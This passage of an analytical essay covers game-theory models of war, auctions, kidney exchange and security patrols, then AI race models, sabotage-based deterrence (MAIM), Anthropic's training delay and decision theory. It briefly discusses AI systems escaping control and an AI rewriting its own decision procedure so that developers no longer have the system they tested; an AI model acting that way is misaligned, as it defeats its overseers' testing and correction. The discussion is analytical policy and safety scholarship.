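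*p* − *c*₍A₎ and *p* + *c*₍B₎.

The range is as wide as the two sides' costs added together, so it exists whenever war costs anything. Fearon assumes only that there is some true probability of victory, that the territory is divisible, and that neither leader enjoys gambling for its own sake. Under these assumptions, A's expectation of gaining from a war cannot explain why the war happened. If A now holds only 0.3 of the territory, it expects to gain by fighting, but B would do better to hand over another 0.25 than to fight.

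One explanation that survives is private information, combined with a reason to lie about it. Suppose A makes a single demand, and does not know whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3. B will accept a demand of up to 0.7 in the first case and up to 0.9 in the second. If A demands 0.7, it gets 0.7 for certain. If it demands 0.9, it gets that from the B with high costs and a war worth 0.5 from the other. The bigger demand is better for A when

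0.9*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) > 0.7,

where *q* is the chance that B's costs are high. This is true once *q* is above 1/2. At *q* = 0.6, A demands 0.9, and four times in ten there is a war that neither side needed.

B can't prevent this by announcing that its costs are low, because it would say so even if they were high. To be convincing, B has to do something that a less determined government would avoid, such as mobilising troops at a real risk of war. Fearon points out that trying to prove determination can therefore raise the danger of war.

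He found this pattern in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already written that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor also concealed how far he was backing Austria, to avoid looking like the aggressor, so the British may have been slow to see that they needed to warn him more strongly.

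In 1904 the private information was about military strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. To convince the Russians, Japan would have had to reveal information that helped them prepare.

The other main explanation is that one side cannot commit to keeping a bargain. Suppose the territory is worth 1 in each of two years, a war this year settles who has it in both, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning now, but B is growing, and by next year A's chance will be 10 per cent. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 to A. Next year a war would be worth nothing to A, so B could then take everything. Even if B gives A the whole territory this year, A gets only 1 in total, so it attacks. Both would prefer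 a deal in which A keeps 0.6 of the territory each year, because A would get 1.2 in total and B would get 0.8, compared with 0.7 from a war. But A cannot rely on that deal, because nobody can make B honour it next year.

Fearon also considered disputes over indivisible things, such as a throne. He found this explanation less convincing because rulers can compensate each other or draw lots. Powell (2006) argued that such cases are really commitment problems, because the two sides could draw lots for the throne but the loser might then fight anyway.

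This was an advance on what RAND had, because Fearon's argument rules out several popular explanations of war without needing exact payoffs. The argument is much weaker at explaining when wars happen, since governments always have secrets and can never fully bind themselves. *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) accepts Fearon's conditions as necessary but argues that they are not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

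### Walt's complaint

By the late 1990s such models were common enough in political science to worry scholars who didn't build them. Walt (1999), in *Rigor or Rigor Mortis*, agreed that mathematics makes arguments more precise, and gave Powell's result about resolve as an example. But he thought the models had produced few new ideas and that modellers rarely checked them against evidence. Scholars had known for decades that nobody enforces promises between states, so he considered "commitment problem" a new name for an old idea, and he thought "private information" had much the same effects as secrecy. By his figures, four leading journals published 89 articles with formal models between 1989 and 1998, and only 35 contained systematic evidence.

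One of his examples was a 1989 book by Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose. In their model, a system of states is completely stable only if one state has exactly half of all the resources. A weak state in danger can therefore save itself by giving resources to the strongest state until that state has half. Walt observed that real states are notoriously reluctant to do this.

He also objected that players in these models revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, which people in experiments often don't follow. In the island example, the rule raises the challenger's estimate that the defender is tough from one in five to one in three. If the challenger instead treats an army as proof of toughness, every weak defender can bluff safely and the calculated equilibrium is useless.

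In *The Modeling Enterprise and Security Studies* (1999), Powell drew the opposite conclusion from the same count. He thought 40 per cent was a sign of serious interest in testing, and noted that two of the field's most influential non-mathematical works contained no systematic tests either. Neither man had a comparable figure for articles without models, so the count can't settle their disagreement.

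Powell was more persuasive about clarity. Walt had treated the cost of fighting as essentially the same thing as the balance between attack and defence. Powell wrote both down. If a country wins 60 per cent of the time when it attacks and 50 per cent when it is the one under attack, the advantage of attacking is

(0.6 − *c*) − (0.5 − *c*) = 0.1,

whatever the cost of fighting, *c*. On this definition, war can become much more expensive without any change in the temptation to strike first.

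Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow argued that logical consistency has to come before originality or evidence, because anything follows from assumptions that contradict each other. They acknowledged that they and a colleague had once published a surprising equilibrium that turned out to be a mathematical mistake. Because all the assumptions were stated, the mistake came to light and there was nothing to debate. Martin (1999), in *The Contributions of Rational Choice*, surveyed six journals and concluded that Walt had no reason to fear a takeover by modellers.

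Powell called his own essay and Walt's "exercises in rhetoric", because each had picked examples that suited him. Powell's examples were corrections to what scholars believed, and none was a government decision that the theory had changed. Military writers still use the theory modestly. A study of coercion published by the Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute in 2022 uses game theory to find "rules of thumb" and does not claim to predict behaviour. Kahn and Mann had recommended about the same use in 1957.

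### Auctions

Economists meanwhile began using game theory to write the rules of new games, rather than to predict how people would play a given one.

In 1961 William Vickrey analysed a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a licence is worth 70 to you. If the best rival bid is 60, you win by bidding 70 and pay 60, and bidding more would gain you nothing. If the best rival bid is 80, you could win only by paying more than the licence is worth to you. So 70 is your best bid whatever the others do. Nobody has to guess anyone's payoffs, because the rules give each bidder a reason to reveal their own.

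New Zealand sold radio spectrum this way in 1990, without a minimum price. In one sale the winner bid 100,000 New Zealand dollars and paid 6, the second-highest bid. The theory of how to bid was correct, but the government had too few bidders and looked foolish.

The US Federal Communications Commission took more advice. A company that wants a national network needs licences that fit together, and if the government sells them one at a time, the company has to bid for the first without knowing whether it will get the rest. Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee designed an auction that sells all the licences at once over many rounds. Bidders see the prices after each round and can switch to other licences. They lose the right to bid later if they don't keep bidding, so they can't hold back until the end.

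In July 1994 the Commission sold ten paging licences in 47 rounds for 617 million dollars. Over the next twenty years its auctions raised more than 120 billion dollars. That sum mostly reflects the airwaves' value, and a simpler auction would have raised much of it. But an auction's details can matter a great deal. In 2000 Britain raised about 650 euros per inhabitant from its third-generation mobile phone licences, while Switzerland raised about 20 after mergers and withdrawals left four bidders for four licences.

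### Kidneys

Many people with kidney failure have a relative who is willing to give them a kidney but is not compatible. Two such pairs can trade if each donor is compatible with the other pair's patient. In 2004 Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver published a method for organising these trades among many pairs, and worked with surgeons in New England to set up an exchange. The United States went from a handful of these transplants a year around 2000 to about a thousand a year in the early 2020s.

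Kidney exchange also has Fearon's commitment problem. If your relative gives first, mine may back out, and no contract can force anyone to give up a kidney. Surgeons solved this by doing all the operations at the same time, which takes four operating rooms for a single trade. Later they found a way to use fewer rooms at once. If a stranger starts a chain by donating to the first patient, that patient's relative can donate to the second patient some weeks later, and so on. A donor who backs out breaks the chain, but the next pair hasn't given up its own kidney and can still trade it.

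Hospitals have their own interests. A hospital that can match two of its pairs internally may keep them out of the national pool, even though those pairs would have helped patients who are hard to match. Some exchanges now reward hospitals for enrolling their easy-to-match pairs.

### Patrols

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program from the University of Southern California to decide where to put road checkpoints and dog patrols. The Federal Air Marshal Service adopted a similar program in 2009, and the Coast Guard introduced one in Boston harbour in 2011.

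The game would have been familiar at RAND. Suppose an attack would do 6 units of damage at a large terminal and 3 at a small one, and a single patrol stops any attack at the terminal it is guarding. If the patrol always guards the large terminal, the attacker goes to the small one and does 3. If the patrol chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker goes to the large one and does 3 on average. If the patrol guards the large terminal two times in three, an attack on either terminal does 2 on average. The designers assume that an attacker has watched the airport for weeks and knows these probabilities, but doesn't know which terminal the patrol will guard that day.

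Real schedules are far bigger. There are about 17 trillion ways to assign ten teams of air marshals to a hundred flights, so the programs work with each flight's chance of having a team on board instead of listing them all.

Attacks are so rare that it is hard to judge how well the patrols work. In Boston, Coast Guard staff who played attackers thought the new schedules deterred them better, which is encouraging but only an opinion.

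### What the successes have in common

In each of these cases, someone controls the procedure. The Commission can exclude a bidder who ignores its rules, and an exchange decides which trades to propose. The payoffs are also fairly easy to measure, or the people who know them will report them. Companies can put a price on a licence, and a laboratory can test whether a kidney matches. And the procedure runs repeatedly, so its designers can see what went wrong and fix it.

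RAND's tactical problems had some of these features. The interceptor either destroyed the bomber or didn't, the physics of guns and aircraft limited what each side could do, and a rule for opening fire would have applied to many pilots. The Prim-Read model, which did influence policy, also resembles the airport patrols in that the attacker can study the defence in advance.

Security patrols are the least certain of the three successes, for the same reasons that troubled RAND. The attacker doesn't have to follow anyone's rules, and the damage figures are experts' guesses. But the police don't need exact numbers to do better than a fixed schedule. In the example above, guarding the large terminal anywhere between half and all of the time keeps the average damage below 3, which is better than always guarding the same terminal.

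Two governments in a crisis have no auctioneer to set and enforce rules. The closest equivalent is a treaty they negotiate, which can set limits on what each may build and rules for what the other may inspect. But a bidder who withdraws from a spectrum auction can lose a deposit, while the United States could leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by giving six months' notice.

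## What do game models contribute to the debate on AI races and deterrence?

Unlike bidders in an auction, companies and governments competing to build advanced AI have no auctioneer to set the rules. Each wants to be first and knows that careful testing takes time a rival may not spend. Since 2013, researchers have modeled this problem in a series of games. Several of these games lead to opposite recommendations, usually because they differ in one assumption about what the players can see or how they can respond.

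### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) set out the founding model, in which *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

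A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by taking more risks.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning, rather than letting an equally careful rival win, is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

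*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*).

With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 1/2, and half of all races end in disaster. Each team gets 1/4 on average, although each would get 1/2 if both took full precautions. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each team's best choice for itself leaves both worse off, but here the teams choose from a continuous range of precaution levels instead of between two options.

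If each team knows its own capability, *x*, the equilibrium rule with the same numbers is *s* = *x*/2. When the other team follows this rule, its score is half its capability, so you beat it with probability 2(*x* − *s*). Your average payoff is then 2*s*(*x* − *s*), which is highest at *s* = *x*/2. The strongest possible team, with *x* = 1, is as careful as before. Every weaker team is less careful, because it knows it will probably lose otherwise. The more capable team still wins, and its capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

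If every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and *e* is the enmity between the teams. That is just careless enough to leave the runner-up no reason to compete. If enmity is 1 and the two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the leader chooses *s* = 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent.

These are the general formulas, as long as µ is small enough that no team takes full precautions:

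| What teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*) |
| Their own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − µ*n*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] |

And these are the chances of disaster for two teams, in per cent, including cases where some teams do take full precautions:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
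|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |

In every row, the outcome is safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. Once teams know their own strength, whether it is safer for them to know their rivals' as well depends on the numbers used in the model. Sharing that information makes the outcome safer in the second row, where enmity is low, but less safe in the third. With five teams instead of two, the 50 per cent in the first row rises to 80 per cent.

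People could see without equations that fiercer rivalry or more rivals would make teams less careful. The result about information did come from the mathematics, but it is also the one that has held up least well in later models.

### What later models changed

Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety once, whereas *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*.

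In the older model, when everyone's capability is public, a tie is the most dangerous position because no one has a lead that would leave room for safety precautions. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a tie can be safer than a gap. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard takes more risks while it is behind and becomes more careful once it catches up. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard gives up when it is behind, so a close race is more dangerous than a gap.

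Safety research can also increase the danger. In a simplified example, a disaster does a state 1 unit of harm and losing the race does 0.3. If both states wait until the technology is safe, each wins half the time, so the expected harm from waiting is 0.15. A state that deploys at once wins unless it causes a disaster, so its expected harm equals the risk of disaster. It therefore waits if the risk is 16 per cent. If researchers reduce the risk to 14 per cent, it deploys, and the chance of disaster rises from 0 to 14 per cent. In the full model, with enmity at 0.3, states always deploy their most powerful version when its risk is below about 17 per cent, and a much more cautious equilibrium exists above about 20 per cent. Large enough improvements in safety still reduce the danger, but small ones can fail to, and a laboratory can't learn from the model which side of the threshold it is on.

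Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Let a firm's own progress raise its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lower them at rate β, and let safety advance at a fraction *g* of a racing firm's speed. What happens depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs,

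(1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α.

In one example, α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, so the cutoffs for the hazard are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. Above 1, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium and all-out racing no longer is. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria. At a hazard of 0.9, each firm gets 0.40 if both keep pace with safety and 0.345 if both race. But a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then finds the rival still racing, gets 0.340.

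Below the lower cutoff, both firms do better if they race than if they both hold back. At a constant hazard of 0.4, racing together is worth about 0.417 to each firm, compared with 0.40 for restraint, so they would not sign an agreement to slow down even if someone could enforce it. The race harms people who are not players in the game, and the firms ignore that harm because they count only their own profits.

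Fudenberg and Koh also find that information about a rival can help firms avoid a race, whereas Armstrong and colleagues find it dangerous. Suppose a firm can hide its progress for a while. With a constant hazard of 0.9, mutual restraint is worth 0.40. Cheating is worth 0.38 if the rival notices after 0.3 units of time, but 0.41 if the rival needs a full unit, in which case restraint breaks down. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once and can use information only to gamble, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see and so can threaten to race if the other side does.

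Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put numbers on a race among three laboratories. Each asks whether another month of delay would reduce the danger enough to be worth it. If one rule bound them all, the month would only have to make up for discounting, at 0.25 per cent a month. A lab on its own counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, and it also gives up some of its chance of winning the market. With *N* labs, a discount rate *r*, a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, and κ for how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, its hurdle is

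*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π = 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 per cent,

which is 33 times as high. In the model, racing labs get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months and the chance is 6 per cent. If only one lab adopts that slow pace, the others slow down only partly and the chance is 57 per cent, so one lab's restraint achieves about 27 per cent of what the rule would.

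Gan calls these figures illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. When Gan starts from 25 per cent instead, the common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points rather than 69. We can safely conclude from the model that a rule for everyone lowers the risk more than one lab's restraint, as most people would have guessed, but how much more depends on the inputs.

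### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Many people argue about AI races with a much simpler game in mind. In 2025 RAND published a report by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon called *A prisoner's dilemma in the race to artificial general intelligence*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites it, warns that whoever is prepared to abandon safety may get there first. On this view, two governments face payoffs like these, with A's first:

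| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If an AI race between two rivals, A and B, is modeled as a prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for A whatever B does. A would race even if it knew B was trustworthy, and a pause by one side would benefit the other. The useful policies change the payoffs, such as a treaty with inspections and penalties, or a long relationship in which each side can retaliate.

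Now suppose that a country racing alone may lose control of what it builds, so that the lone racer gets 2 instead of 4:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Schelling's game of surprise attack has the same structure. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but may race if it doesn't trust the other to hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 3*q* to A and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so A should hold back when *q* is above 1/2. In this game, reassurance, visits and a visible first step can be enough to persuade both sides to hold back, without penalties. A government that talks up the race to frighten its rival may cause the race it wanted to avoid.

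Which table applies can depend on a single probability. If a safe victory is worth 4 and a disaster would be 10 worse, racing alone is worth 4 − 10*p*, where *p* is the chance of disaster. This falls below 3 once *p* passes 10 per cent. Two officials who reason correctly and agree about everything except whether *p* is 5 or 20 per cent will therefore recommend opposite policies.

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, also uses game theory. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they concluded that a race to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) would defeat its own purpose by raising the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the systems. If they are right, a government gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, and the second table is the better model.

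*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much less hopeful. It starts from a nuclear standoff in which a first strike costs *I*, succeeds with probability π and otherwise brings retaliation that costs *D*. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

[*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π.

For example, if π is 0.9 and *I* is 8, the prize has to be worth 120 when the loss from retaliation is 1,000, and 1,120 when the loss is 10,000, so a more destructive war is easier to deter. In the paper's AI race, a player cannot reduce the chance of catastrophe by waiting. The expected loss from catastrophe is therefore the same whether the player races or waits, so even a worse catastrophe would not deter the player from racing.

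The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on the rival going ahead regardless. In both tables above, a player who is sure the rival will do so should race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, because the danger depends on the most advanced system in existence, and the rival may then slow down too. So the two papers differ on how a rival would behave, which is an empirical question that calculation can't settle.

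Some critics think none of these tables fits. One objection, made in an essay published by Lawfare, is that AI competition, unlike a race, has no finish line. This difference affects the mathematics, because Armstrong and colleagues' model has a single winner who takes everything, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms go on earning profits in second place. The tables also have only two players and treat each country as one decision-maker, an assumption that worried Helmer at RAND in 1948.

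### Has anyone measured the payoffs?

The closest thing to a measurement is a laboratory experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development was faster and earned more immediately, but each player who chose it accumulated risk, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent in different versions. Participants' risk preferences did not fully explain their choices. They also responded to their opponents' actions, tended to stick with their early choices, and took risks for fear of falling behind.

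This supports Stafford and colleagues' view that a competitor who is behind will gamble. But the experimenters chose the payoffs, as Flood and Dresher did in 1950, so the results show how people behave in such a race, not whether AI companies are in one. Reckless participants also endangered only themselves, whereas the argument about AI is mostly about disasters that everyone shares. An earlier mathematical model, in *To regulate or not* (2019), made the same simplification.

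To apply these models to real companies and governments, modellers have had to rely on opinion, because there are no records of superintelligence to estimate from, just as Hitch had no records of nuclear wars. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of catastrophe of 5 to 10 per cent, while the AI Futures Project gives 75 per cent for a race at full speed. These estimates are of somewhat different things, but with the payoffs in the example above, one implies a prisoner's dilemma and the other a stag hunt.

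### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Countries that cannot trust each other to hold back might still be deterred by threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains that a state that builds superintelligence will either control it and be able to threaten its rivals' security, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals are worse off either way, so they have reason to sabotage the project, for example with cyberattacks. A state that expects sabotage may not start the project.

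This is informal bargaining theory in Schelling's manner, and the argument does not depend on any equation. A small game shows what it leaves open. Suppose country A is considering a bid for superintelligence. Success would be worth 100 to A and would cost country B 60, while a failed bid would cost A 20. B can attack the project, which costs B 20 in retaliation and risk of war, and the attack works with probability *d*. B will attack if

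60*d* > 20, or *d* > 1/3,

and A will go ahead even though it expects an attack if

100(1 − *d*) − 20*d* > 0, or *d* < 5/6.

If *d* is below 1/3, B does nothing and A builds its system. If *d* is above 5/6, the threat of sabotage deters A from building. Between those values, A builds and B attacks, so the ability to sabotage produces a conflict instead of preventing one. The payoffs are invented, but a middle range like this exists whenever A values the system enough to risk an attack and B fears it enough to launch one.

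*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues similarly, without a formal model, that a regime of threatened sabotage would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and do enough damage to it. The paper describes possible attacks of increasing severity, from hacking and poisoning models to destroying data centres and chip supplies. It says such a regime would probably be safer than an international arms race, but warns that countries might still build an AI that nobody can control.

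B also has trouble proving that *d* is high, because if it shows A how it would break into A's computers, A can fix the vulnerability. Japan had the same problem in 1904, in Fearon's example.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) accepts that mutual deterrence could slow both sides down, but raises concerns about escalation. MAIM's supporters treat missile strikes on data centres as a last resort, after covert sabotage and other measures. If AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes are the only threat left, and the paper argues that this would be dangerously unstable. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* also rejects MAIM.

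Analysts at RAND took up the nuclear comparison soon after the proposal appeared. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, describe MAIM as an analogue of mutual assured destruction in which rivals answer a bid for dominance with preventive sabotage. MAIM differs greatly from nuclear deterrence in that a country has to attack first, based on its own judgment that a rival is getting close to dominance, whereas a nuclear power can wait until it has been attacked and then retaliate. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

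*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws a different lesson from the Cold War. It argues that the United States should make its AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack or a rival's breakthrough, much as Wohlstetter and Schelling advised protecting bombers and missiles. MAIM needs data centres to stay vulnerable, because the threat of sabotage deters only if sabotage would work. In nuclear strategy, Schelling wanted each side's weapons to be safe and its cities exposed. The dispute therefore depends on whether a data centre is more like a missile silo or a city, which cannot be determined from a model of the nuclear standoff.

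In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. States would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so they argue for measures that make the threats more stable. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM would introduce a new danger, but a weaker answer to the problem of the middle range, because a state can have a real urge to attack without deterring its rival.

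The critics' case is no more mathematical than the proposal. Game theory makes a fairly small but useful contribution here by distinguishing B's willingness to attack from A's willingness to stop, a distinction that the word "deterrence" tends to obscure.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow down. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company that makes the Claude models. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of other American AI firms soon voiced support, which required no sacrifice from them. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails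 in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the delay was at least six weeks, that it was meant mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve the next.

In the first table above, Anthropic's restraint is a mistake, because it gives up ground while its rivals keep racing. In the second, restraint could be a sensible opening if it persuades them that Anthropic would hold back when they do. Amodei has a third theory, a "race to the top", in which job candidates choose Anthropic partly for its safety practices and tell the companies they turned down, which then copy those practices. If this works, restraint attracts talent and changes the payoffs, so the company can keep being careful even if nobody follows. Amodei cites experience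 in recruiting as evidence but gives no model.

In Gan's model, a lab that slows down can't count on its rivals to do the same. Near the racing equilibrium, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down only if the prize for winning is more than three times what each lab would be worth anyway. If the prize is less than that, they speed up. In Gan's baseline, the prize is exactly three times that value, so a small slowdown by one lab doesn't change the others' speed.

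The delay may also set a company back too little to convince rivals. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thought this slightly too low. The 14-day wait would matter more, pushing back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress. Both estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a company with no intention of slowing down could copy the six-week delay and lose little time.

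Amodei still considers stopping altogether "infeasible and undesirable". Roger Dearnaley defended this position with rough numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Dearnaley argued that if things would go well 80 per cent of the time with Anthropic moving quickly, and 60 per cent of the time with somebody else doing so, Anthropic should not stop alone.

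This calculation takes the rivals' behaviour as given. To make it a game, suppose that a stop by everyone would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 per cent, and that the others would follow Anthropic with probability *x*. Stopping is then better if

0.95*x* + 0.6(1 − *x*) > 0.8,

or when *x* is above about 57 per cent. Everything depends on *x*, and the delay may be worth more as a cheap way to learn about it than as a way to gain time.

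Amodei mainly proposes a law that would bind every American company and include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The informal argument for such a law is consistent with the game models. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, but it covers only safety controls and audits and doesn't limit speed. Gan concludes that it leaves each lab with as much reason to race as before. Lifland wants to go further and pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China.

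Another commenter on LessWrong asked how anyone outside Anthropic could tell whether the delay was real. The company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers on to the next stage of work. The answer matters to rivals because, in Fudenberg and Koh's calculation, restraint fails if cheating stays hidden for too long. Anthropic has begun to work with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as an employee. They could shorten the time that cheating stays hidden if they are allowed to tell Anthropic's competitors what they see.

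## What has formal decision theory contributed to AI safety?

An AI system is more open to inspection than the company that develops it. An outside evaluator can look through the company's records but can't read its managers' minds, whereas the developer can copy the AI system, run it thousands of times to predict what it will do, or give its code to someone else. Some AI safety researchers thought these possibilities exposed a gap in the theory of rational choice. Many of them worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit.

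RAND's theorists assumed that a rational player picks the action with the highest average payoff. More recently, decision theorists have disagreed about how to calculate that average when someone has predicted your choice, or when a copy of you faces the same choice.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time put the million in the opaque box only if the prediction was that you would leave the $1,000 behind. The predictor has now gone. Your winnings, in dollars, are:

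| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Evidential decision theory judges an action by what you would expect to happen if you learned that you had taken it. By this standard, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000, or $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000, or $11,000, so you should take one.

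Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes. If the million is already there with probability *q*, taking one box has an expected value of 1,000,000*q* and taking both has an expected value of 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so taking both is $1,000 better whatever *q* is.

This conflict arises even with a much less accurate predictor. Taking one box is better by the evidential calculation whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

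Evidential theory does worse in other cases. Suppose smoking were harmless, but a lesion caused both a love of smoking and cancer. Someone who enjoys smoking might refuse a cigarette because smoking would be bad news about the lesion, although refusing can't remove it. (Some defenders of the theory reply that the smoker already knows about the craving, so the choice adds no further evidence.)

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a prisoner's dilemma between two people who reason in exactly the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Causal reasoners defect and get $1,000 each. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the other player in place of the predictor. Steven Brams and David Lewis pointed out the resemblance in the 1970s,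 as *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) recounts. Two people rarely reason identically, but anyone with a program's files can make an exact copy of it.

The disagreement could matter for safety because a causal reasoner who expects to meet such a predictor would want to become a one-boxer beforehand. An AI that reasoned this way would have a motive to rewrite itself. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on LessWrong, calls such self-modification inherently risky. If the AI did rewrite itself, its developers might no longer have the system they tested.

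### Choosing a policy in advance

According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced a harder puzzle, counterfactual mugging, in March 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks you for $100. On tails, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads. Paying now just loses $100, so causal and evidential reasoners both refuse. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying was worth

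0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950.

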